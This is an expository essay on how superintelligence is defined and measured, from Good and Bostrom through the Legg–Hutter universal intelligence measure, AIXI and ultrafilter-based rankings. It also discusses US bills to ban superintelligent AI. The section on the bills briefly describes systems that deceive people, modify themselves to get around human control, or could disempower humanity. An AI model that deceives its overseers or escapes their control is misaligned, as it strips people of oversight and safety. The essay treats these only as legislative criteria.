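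In his 2014 definition, Bostrom dropped "the best" and wrote only of humans. If he meant typical humans, the requirement would be much weaker. The middle score among Ana, Ben and Cai is 50 on every task, so the machine beats the group's typical member by 30 points on each task without being the best at any of them. Bostrom almost certainly meant something stronger, since the rest of the book is about machines that people could not outwit. But anyone who quotes the definition without the rest of the book has to choose a reference group. Neuroscientist Christof Koch's review of the book in Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, distinguishes an AI more intelligent than the average person from one more intelligent than "any person alive".

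Chalmers's definition of AI+ requires a most intelligent human, so AI+ would be undefined for a population like Ana, Ben and Cai if we compared them by majority of tasks. He recognises that his definitions make sense only if we can compare the intelligence of different systems. He therefore adopts the "simplifying assumption" that some measure gives every system a value, and later considers how to argue without that assumption. Such a measure would place Ana, Ben and Cai on one scale, so the cycle could not arise.

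The problem of word order recurs in the Statement's phrase "all humans". A machine that was second best at each of a million tasks, with a different specialist ahead of it each time, would outperform every individual human on essentially all tasks, but there would be no task on which it outperformed all humans. "All humans" could also mean humanity working together, which would be much harder to outperform. Ana, Ben and Cai could score 90, 85 and 95 as a team if they gave each task to whoever was best at it.

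### Which tasks?

Good's definition avoids the ambiguity of "most", because "every person on every task" and "every task against every person" describe the same comparisons. For his next step to work, "all the intellectual activities" must mean each activity rather than their total. He reasons that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of these activities. A machine that surpassed people only in total could still be poor at design.

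Bostrom's "practically every field" is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't specify which fields the machine can fail in. If machine design could be one of them, Good's inference would no longer hold. Bostrom did list scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields the definition should cover. He also used the definition to argue that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They do many things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

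His 2009 wording, "every significant cognitive domain", allows no exceptions, but someone still has to decide which domains are significant. If people still beat the machine at some task, a critic might call that an important gap, while the machine's developer might call the task trivial. They could disagree about this even if they both accepted the test results and the definition.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that value judgments of this kind are unavoidable. It describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates behaviour, so anyone who lists the tasks that count must decide which abilities are worth having. The paper finds the same choices in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with roughly human abilities. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines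 AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that counts only paid work.

Even with that standard, "most" could refer to the number of kinds of work or to their value. Suppose an economy has nine kinds of work worth $10 billion a year each and a tenth worth $100 billion. A machine that outperforms people only at the tenth covers 10% of the kinds of work but 53% of their value. "Humans" is as unclear in the charter as in Bostrom's 2014 definition, because outperforming the typical accountant is much easier than outperforming the best one.

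### How large a margin?

"Far", "much", "vastly", "greatly" and "significantly" don't specify an amount. On a single task, one could replace them with a number, such as half as many errors or a tenth of the time. But making half as many errors in translation is hard to compare with planning a journey in a tenth of the time, so separate margins for each task would not give an overall margin in intelligence.

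A machine is AI+ in Chalmers's sense if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human by any margin. To be AI++, it must be at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse, which requires a comparison of gaps. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some measure, the most intelligent human 10 and a machine 30. The machine is 20 above the human, who is 9 above the mouse, so the machine is AI++. If we take base-10 logarithms, the scores become 0, 1 and 1.48. The machine is now only 0.48 above the human, who is 1 above the mouse, so it is no longer AI++. It is still AI+, because the order hasn't changed. Chalmers's definition of AI++ therefore needs a scale that includes mice and on which the sizes of gaps can be meaningfully compared.

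Definitions also differ over whether speed counts. Koch describes three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. One thinks better than people do, another is like a team of Einsteins, and a third just works much faster, so it might reach general relativity in an hour instead of the decade Einstein took. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. By that standard, a machine that thought exactly as Einstein did but thousands of times faster would be no more intelligent than Einstein, even though it would easily beat him on timed tests.

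It is easier to show that a machine fails Good's or Bostrom's definition than to show that it meets either one. A single intellectual activity at which a person still does better shows that the machine is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but no finite number of victories can show that it is. Bostrom's "practically every" even lets a defender dismiss a defeat as a permitted exception.

### Percentiles and other tests

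Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make such comparisons more precise in a 2023 paper that ranks AI systems by level. Their "competent" level requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" requires the 90th, "virtuoso" requires the 99th, and "superhuman" requires outperforming everyone. For each task, they compare the machine with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing with that of people fluent in English. They placed the general chatbots of 2023 at "emerging", a level below "competent".

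Percentiles suit this purpose because they require only a ranking on each task. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Morris and her colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models and were inspired by the levels of automation in self-driving cars. But they left out physical tasks without explaining why. Other researchers use Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. A system could fail this test and still reach the top of the DeepMind scale.

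A machine's percentile on each task can differ from its percentile among people overall. Suppose a machine is at the 90th percentile on each of 20 tasks, and skill at one task is unrelated to skill at the others. About 88% of people would beat the machine on at least one task, but only one person in 1.4 million would beat it on most of them. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, which would bring both figures closer to 10%. Still, an "expert" machine with no weak spots could be better than almost every individual on most tasks, even if a tenth of skilled people were better than it on each task.

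The superhuman level means beating the best member at each task, and a random sample of people can't establish that. If a machine beats all 1,000 people in a random sample of the world's population, up to about 0.3% of the population, or 24 million people, could still be better than it, at the 95% confidence level. Testing the machine against the acknowledged best makes more sense, as IBM did when its computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997. But few abilities have a world championship, and there is no generally accepted way to find the world's wisest person or best parent.

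Other writers have proposed tests that don't rank the machine against anyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. They also cite Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's test of whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. These tests are easier to carry out than a comparison with all of humanity. But a machine could pass them while being worse than many people at the same work, since "acceptable" is a lower standard than "best" and some investors have made money faster.

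### Superintelligence in US bills

Vague wording that is tolerable in a philosophical argument can decide a criminal case. By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain were trying to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, has not become law.

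Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. If the comparison is with a typical person, the word "match" means that AI equal to that person across a broad range of tasks counts as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use the word for something beyond AGI, which would only equal human reasoning. A "broad range" can also be less than half of all tasks, so a system might qualify even if people were better at most things.

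The bill they introduced on September 23 seems stricter on both points. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This removes the problem of ties and sets the threshold at more than half. The test does not specify which humans a court should compare the system with. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cai, the ban would cover the machine if "human performance" meant the typical member's, because the machine beats that on every task. It would also cover the machine if the developer had to compare it with each person separately, but not if human performance meant the best that any person can do on each task.

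The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. Suppose there are eight tasks in mathematics, one in music and one in diplomacy, and a machine is better than people at all the mathematics tasks but neither of the others. It is then better at eight of the ten tasks but in only one of the three domains. If "or" means that either majority is enough, this narrow machine counts as a superintelligence.

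In news reports, even these qualifications tend to disappear. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and quotes Sanders's worry about AI that becomes "smarter than human beings". That is enough to explain the bill's purpose, but a developer could not use it to decide whether a particular model was legal. The decision matters because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones (Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). If the standard is a typical adult and the tasks are mostly written, the leading models of late 2026 probably exceed it already.

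An earlier Senate bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a system would have to match or exceed human performance across most domains, operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially be able to modify itself to get around human control. It would have to meet all three conditions, so a system that only beat people at most tests would not qualify.

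Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it is more intelligent than anyone. This fits the aim stated in the Sanders office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, of stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". A system could be dangerous without general intelligence, and Koch gives the example of a narrow military AI connected to nuclear missiles. Evaluators could not safely test for the ability described in the bill by letting a system try, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or deception.

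The bill accordingly bans any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. "Greatly" is as vague here as in Bostrom's definition, but researchers can at least measure the acceleration, even if they disagree about whether it is great. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that models from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. The bill's sponsors had already announced that current models can automate research, which alone would be enough for a ban.

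The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI is its easiest part to apply. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, which developers can count. But a model trained with better methods can outperform one trained with more operations.

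## Can one number measure every possible agent?

The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, built a measure that gives any agent a single number. It avoids arguments about which tasks test intelligence by including every task that a computer could simulate. But someone still has to decide how much weight each task gets, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

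### From a ranking to a number

The theory treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, chooses an action. The environment, which could be a game of chess or a whole simulated world, returns an observation and a reward, and then the agent acts again. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action after any possible history of actions, observations and rewards.

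*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) defines an "intelligence order relation" on policies. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected future reward is at least as high after every possible history. The expected reward is an average over all computable environments that fit the history so far, with simpler environments given more weight. If policy P has a higher expected reward than policy Q after one history and a lower one after another, neither ranks above the other, so this is only a partial order.

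Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived a number from this relation. Their measure looks at a policy's prospects only once, before anything has happened, so it can compare any two policies. It formalises the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

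where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its responses, so games of chance are included.

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. Rewards are never negative, and no environment may give more than 1 in total. This cap also deals with a problem about timing. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with an environment that gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. One agent chooses at random. A second makes the wrong choice for 100 turns, the right one until turn 5,000, and random choices after that. After 100 turns the random agent leads by about 50 to 0, but after 5,000 turns it trails by about 2,500 to 4,900. Which agent did better depends on how soon one wants the rewards. With a capped total, each environment's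 own rewards determine how much early and late success count, so the formula needs no separate setting to weight them.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter also require that no program be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.

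They justify favouring short programs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 on an IQ test should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that reason this way.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about what to believe, and it is not obvious that a task should count for more in a test because its rules are short. Short rules also don't make a task easy or hard. Legg and Hutter point out that a very complex environment is easy if it always gives the maximum reward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which ranks agents by a kind of vote among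 environments, objects that Legg and Hutter's measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments are complex. For example, the measure gives an environment that needs a 100-bit program a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰.

### Two agents and three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. Repeat rewards an agent for repeating its last action, Alternate rewards it for switching between two actions, and Maze rewards it for escaping a maze.

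| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | X's expected reward | Y's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

X scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.575. The same calculation gives 0.5125 for Y. X ranks higher despite doing worse in two of the three environments, because it does much better in the one with the largest weight.

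Legg and Hutter argue that their measure, taken over the full set of environments, ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which actions have paid off scores higher than one that acts at random. Remembering more of the past raises the score, and also planning ahead raises it further. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below even the simplest of these learners, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments.

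Unlike an IQ, the score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. But it has no true zero. Some environments give rewards regardless of what the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing scores above zero.

### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had already defined, has the highest possible score. At each step, it weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the history so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

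AIXI has the best weighted average, but it is not the best agent in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven" (maximum reward forever) and action 1 to "hell" (no reward forever). In the other, the actions are swapped. No agent can do well in both. If these were the only two environments, AIXI would choose the action that leads to heaven in the environment with the greater weight.

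Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that always settles on the right answer eventually. Such programs do exist for agents whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

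Legg and Hutter compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is one without any regularity. No test can check for every possible regularity, but statisticians still know from the definition what their tests are meant to detect. This is a reasonable defence of an uncomputable measure, provided there is one true value for intelligence tests to estimate.

### A change of programming language

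A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and that fixes the language. If the language has a built-in command for mazes, the program for Maze might be the shortest of the three. The table compares the first machine with one on which the program lengths are reversed.

| Reference machine | Weight of Repeat | Weight of Alternate | Weight of Maze | X's score | Y's score |
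|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.575 | 0.5125 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.3125 | 0.6625 |

X and Y behave exactly as before, but Y now scores more than twice as much as X.

Switching machines can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by at most the length of a translator, because any program for one machine will run on another if a translator comes first. But the environment's weight can change by a factor of two for every bit of that length. A 10-bit translator allows a factor of about 1,000, and a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

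Dependence on the choice of machine may be tolerable for predicting sequences. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the machine preserves the form of the guarantee on a predictor's average error, with constants that may be large but don't grow with the length of the sequence. No similar guarantee holds for agents' scores, because multiplying some weights by a constant can reverse a ranking. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI depended only slightly on the machine. By 2007 he and Legg acknowledged that changing the machine could alter agents' relative intelligence, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

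### How far the ranking can change

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be as large as possible. They call a set of weights a universal prior if every environment has a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1. They discount later rewards and scale the total reward so that scores lie between 0 and 1. They also use a slightly larger class of environments, in which a program need only approximate the probabilities from below. An "AIXI for w" maximises expected reward under the prior w, and ε is any positive number, however small.

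| Result | Statement |
|---|---|
| Indifference prior | If rewards after some step m count for nothing, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. |
| Dogmatic prior | For any computable policy π, universal prior w and ε, there is a universal prior w′ with this property: after any history consistent with π, if π's expected reward under w is above ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under w′. |
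| Some AIXIs are stupid | For any universal prior w and any ε, there is a universal prior w′ such that an AIXI for w′ scores less than ε above the lowest possible score under w. |
| AIXI is stupid on some measures | For any AIXI and any ε, there is a universal prior under which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε. |
| Computable policies can be smart | For any computable policy and any ε, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores less than ε below the highest possible score. |

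All but the first of these results depend on one trick. Any universal prior remains universal if most of its weight is put on a single environment and the other weights shrink but stay above zero.

The fourth result has the simplest proof. For any AIXI, we can define an environment in which its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and give this environment a weight of 1 − ε. The AIXI then scores at most ε, all of it from other environments, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. Such an environment can also distort the spacing of scores. If it has 99.9% of the weight, every policy scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

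For the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the old weights by ε/2. While the agent follows π, it never sees evidence against the threat. If ε is 0.1, it keeps assigning the threat a probability of about 91%. Deviating from π can therefore earn at most 0.091 on average, while following π earns more than 0.1, so the agent follows π.

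If π is "do nothing", an AIXI with this prior does nothing for any chosen number of steps, and discounting makes later rewards negligible. AIXI has the highest score under its own prior, so doing nothing must score almost as high under that prior. This proves the last result in the table. The proof of the third result uses a π that scores close to the minimum under w. Such a π can always be computable, because a finite table can list what the worst policy would do for the first k steps. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this π also scores close to the minimum.

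The indifference prior needs a different construction. Suppose there are two actions. The new reference machine reads m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each of the agent's first m actions. If an action's bit is 1, the machine swaps that action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so every policy has the same expected reward.

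Leike concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". This subjectivity is a bigger problem for agents than for predictors, because a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, while an agent that never tries an action may never learn what it would have led to.

### Every policy is undominated

Dominance needs no weights, so comparing policies by dominance doesn't depend on the reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it across the environments. In 2002 Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy maximising the weighted average, as AIXI does, is always Pareto optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible.

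Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish one policy from another, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any set of environments that contains their whole class. Suppose policy X seems to dominate policy Y. There must then be some history that both can reach and after which they act differently. Leike and Hutter define a "buddy environment" for Y, which reproduces the observations and rewards of that history. If the agent's next action is the one Y would take, it gets the maximum reward forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. Y beats X in this environment, so X doesn't dominate Y.

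If two policies perform differently in any environment, each has a buddy environment where it beats the other, so dominance never places one policy above another. The reversal of X and Y in the example is therefore typical. A prior that puts enough weight on one policy's buddy environment will rank that policy higher. Excluding complicated environments isn't enough to prevent this, because a buddy environment needs only a finite memory.

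### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural choices, but it is surprisingly hard to say what a natural one would be. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would still allow some dogmatic machines. A translator that runs the standard machine's programs on a dogmatic machine needs only about 10 bits when ε is 0.001. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy π, which takes very few bits if the policy is "do nothing". Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

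Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, but he found that no such set exists. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Researchers could still write in other languages by supplying a translator. This agreement would make scores comparable between laboratories, but it wouldn't show that the agreed weights were the right ones.

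*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposes a more principled restriction. It allows negative rewards and gives each environment a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. One can build such a machine by requiring every program to start with POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the rewards. With a symmetric machine, swapping how an agent treats rewards and punishments reverses the sign of its score, and any agent that ignores rewards scores 0.

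This symmetry gives the scale a meaningful zero, and "do nothing" can no longer get a high score. But the POS and NEG construction works with almost any starting machine, so symmetry doesn't determine how much mazes should count compared with chess. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. They see this dependence on the machine as a possible advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. If so, each kind would have its own number.

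### Fewer environments or more exploration

Restricting the set of environments can help if it removes irreversible mistakes. In a 2002 paper, Hutter considered sets of environments in which some policy can eventually earn as much per step as an agent that knew the environment from the start. He proved that a policy that maximises the weighted average will then eventually earn as much too, whatever the positive weights. This covers a standard class of environments in which the agent can always get back to any situation. A bad prior does no lasting harm there, so two AIXIs built for different machines end up equally good. But the result only concerns long-run performance, and two agents that both reach the optimum can differ enormously in how quickly they learn.

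Another solution is to make the agent explore more. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike proved that in every computable environment, the gap between this agent's expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero on average. The guarantee doesn't depend on the reference machine. But an agent can also close the gap by falling into a trap it can't escape, where even the best policy earns very little. Leike and Hutter give this warning about a similar criterion.

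Practical versions of the measure also require choosing a machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate scores by testing agents on randomly generated programs in a very simple language. They acknowledge that the choice of language can significantly affect the results.

Current work treats universal intelligence more as a guide than as a measuring instrument. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, use it to picture a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. They say their use of the score is "not literal", and that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

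Their superintelligence would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all human tasks. It would rank below a human-level system only under a prior that put a lot of weight on the exceptions, or on tasks of no interest to people. But they also assume a "significant difference" in score between the two, and the size of that difference depends on the weights even if the order doesn't.

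## Can agents be ranked without numbers?

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander proposed ranking agents by election. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The method doesn't need program lengths or weights, but it does need a rule for which sets of environments make a majority, because there are infinitely many environments and counting votes won't work.

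Only the order of the agents' scores within each environment matters, so a lead of 10,000 points counts for no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment there is another with the same rules and rewards 10,000 times as large, so the size of a lead is arbitrary.

He also shows why a single well-designed environment could not replace the election. His agents and environments involve no chance, so a second agent can get the same reward as the first in any one environment by replaying the first one's actions from a fixed list. The two would then rank as equals in that environment, even though the second agent ignores everything it observes.

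### What counts as a majority

Alexander takes the rule from mathematical logic. An ultrafilter is a collection of sets of environments that obeys four conditions. We can think of the sets in the collection as the majorities.

| Rule | Why the election needs it |
|---|---|
| The empty set is not a majority | An agent with no votes can't win |
| A majority with more environments added is still a majority | Extra votes can't turn a win into a loss |
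| For any set of environments, either that set or all the others form a majority | Someone has to win |
| The environments that two majorities have in common are also a majority | The ranking has to be transitive |

The fourth rule is stranger than the others. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, illustrate it with a country where the Dog party wins one year and the Cat party wins the next. Under this rule, the people who switched from Dog to Cat could decide the third election by themselves.

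Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the rule is needed anyway. Suppose X beats Y in one majority of environments and Y beats Z in another. Then X beats Z in every environment in both majorities. If that overlap is also a majority, X ranks above Z, so the cycle of Ana, Ben and Cai can't arise.

The ranking is also complete. For any two agents X and Y, the environments fall into three groups: those where X earns more, those where Y earns more, and ties. At most one of these groups can be a majority, because the overlap of two majorities is also a majority, and these groups don't overlap. If neither of the first two groups is a majority, then by the third rule the environments outside each of them form a majority. The overlap of those two majorities is the group of ties, so the ties are a majority.

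With a finite number of environments, these rules always produce a dictator, a single environment whose vote decides every election. If eight environments are split into two groups of four, one group counts as a majority. If that group is split in half, one of the halves also counts as a majority. One more split leaves a single environment that is a majority by itself. This is a version of Arrow's theorem, which shows that any method of combining a finite number of voters' rankings has a dictator if it meets a few reasonable conditions.

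With infinitely many environments, the splitting may never narrow to a single one. Logicians call an ultrafilter without a dictator "free". In 1972 the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved that the methods meeting Arrow's other conditions correspond exactly to the ultrafilters. So Alexander's method meets those conditions and avoids a dictator only because it has infinitely many voters. He adds that other methods might exist, because Arrow's theorem assumes that voters can vote in any combination, whereas an environment's vote in one election limits how it can vote in others.

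### The cost of a complete ranking

Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down. The proofs that they exist use the axiom of choice or a similar principle, and logicians have shown that no constructive proof is possible.

The ranking also depends on which free ultrafilter is chosen. If X beats Y in infinitely many environments and Y beats X in infinitely many others, some free ultrafilters rank X higher and others rank Y higher. Alexander accepts this, and suggests that different ultrafilters might represent different types of intelligence. The choice of ultrafilter therefore has the same role as the choice of reference machine in universal intelligence, although a reference machine, unlike a free ultrafilter, can be described explicitly.

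Testing can't determine the order either. Under a free ultrafilter, removing finitely many environments from a majority leaves a majority, so the results in any finite number of environments, even a billion, have no effect on the ranking.

One of Alexander's theorems concerns an agent that stops playing as soon as its total reward reaches 1, assuming that doing nothing earns 0. If rewards are never negative, this agent can't rank above an otherwise identical one that keeps playing. If rewards can also be negative, it might, because the agent that keeps playing could lose what it has won. Alexander concludes that the order of two such agents should depend on how much one dislikes risk, which is one of many choices implicit in the ultrafilter.

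How agents rank may also depend on the mathematical framework. Alexander and Pedersen looked for ways to convert agents and environments from one framework to another without changing which agent does better. They compared four frameworks with whole-number rewards, which differed in whether agents could involve chance and whether environments could. No two of the four could be converted in both directions. They don't know whether this also holds for fractional rewards.

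They also show how one could reintroduce ratios, by calling X "at least twice as intelligent" as Y if X earns at least twice as much reward in a majority of environments. But this assumes that each environment's rewards have a true zero.

### Do better members make a better team?

Alexander studies these rankings mainly because he can prove theorems about them. In his simplest kind of team, the first member plays the whole game if the first observation from the environment is an even number, and otherwise the second member does. He proved that if A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′.

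This isn't true of average scores. Suppose environments with an even first observation have half the total weight, those with an odd one have the other half, and an agent earns the same in every environment of one kind.

| | Even environments | Odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalist 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
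| Team of generalists | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Team of specialists | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each generalist has a higher average than either specialist, but the specialists make the better team. Alexander left open whether his theorem holds for universal intelligence. Examples like this one show that it doesn't, because universal intelligence is also a weighted average.

The theorem holds in the election because one kind of environment is a majority and the other kind has no influence. Specialist 1 ranks above both generalists if the even environments are the majority, and Specialist 2 does if the odd ones are. Either way, the generalists don't both outrank their counterparts, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

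Alexander also proved that a team always ties with one of its members. If the even environments are the majority, the team of specialists ties with Specialist 1, although the team earns as much as Specialist 1 in every even environment and nine times as much in every odd one. These rankings therefore can't show strong synergy, where a group does better than its best member, which seems to me more a defect of the rankings than a discovery about teams.

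Alexander also defines a more general kind of team, which takes the action its members agree on until their choices first differ. A fixed rule then picks one member for the team to follow from then on. These teams also tie with one of their members. One team is guaranteed to rank above another only if both of its members rank above both of the other team's, because the rule might pick the weaker member of the first team and the stronger member of the second. Members of either kind of team don't divide up a task or correct each other's mistakes, and Alexander admits that his notions of teamwork are narrow.

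*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) instead combines agents into a mixture that behaves as if it picked one member at random at the start. The mixture's expected reward in every environment is therefore the weighted average of its members' expected rewards, and its universal intelligence is the weighted average of theirs. An even mixture of the two specialists scores 0.5, while the team scores 0.9 because it chooses a specialist based on the first observation.

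### Levels beyond the finite numbers

Another of Alexander's proposals uses numbers, but not real numbers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* describes a hypothetical agent in an empty room with nothing to do but list facts forever. The agent "knows" a statement if it would eventually list it. It knows no falsehoods, it knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, and a computer program could generate its list.

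An agent's level depends on which ordinal numbers it can describe, including infinite ones such as ω and ω + 1. Alexander describes these ordinals with programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Nothing | 0 |
| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| Q | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on forever | ω |
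| R | Q | ω + 1 |

Getting from the P programs to Q requires noticing the pattern and writing a program that continues it. Later ordinals require spotting patterns among patterns, and Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes strictly more intelligence than the one before. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose programs it knows to be valid descriptions. An agent that recognises only P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on has level ω.

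His main theorem is that if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, A has a higher level than B. The proof gives A a way to go one step further than B:

1. A considers a program that runs B and prints every description that B knows to be valid.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything this program prints is valid, and therefore that the program is a valid description too.
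3. The program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of B's, which is B's level.
4. A therefore knows a description of B's level, so A's own level must be higher.

If B has level ω, A's level is at least ω + 1. But A can have a higher level than B without knowing B's code. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so there is no infinite sequence of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion.

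The levels probably do not measure intelligence. Alexander gives the example of an agent that accepts ε₀, a very large ordinal, because a trusted mathematics professor says it is an ordinal. This would raise the agent's level above ε₀ without making it much better at anything else. He compares his measure to IQ, which also puts everyone in a single order even though intelligence probably has no such order.

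His argument for using ordinals starts with a master agent that designs an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but less intelligent than the master. If "significantly" means by at least one point, the scores eventually pass every real number, so no real number is high enough for the master. With ordinals, the series can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master can have level ω, which is greater than all of them.

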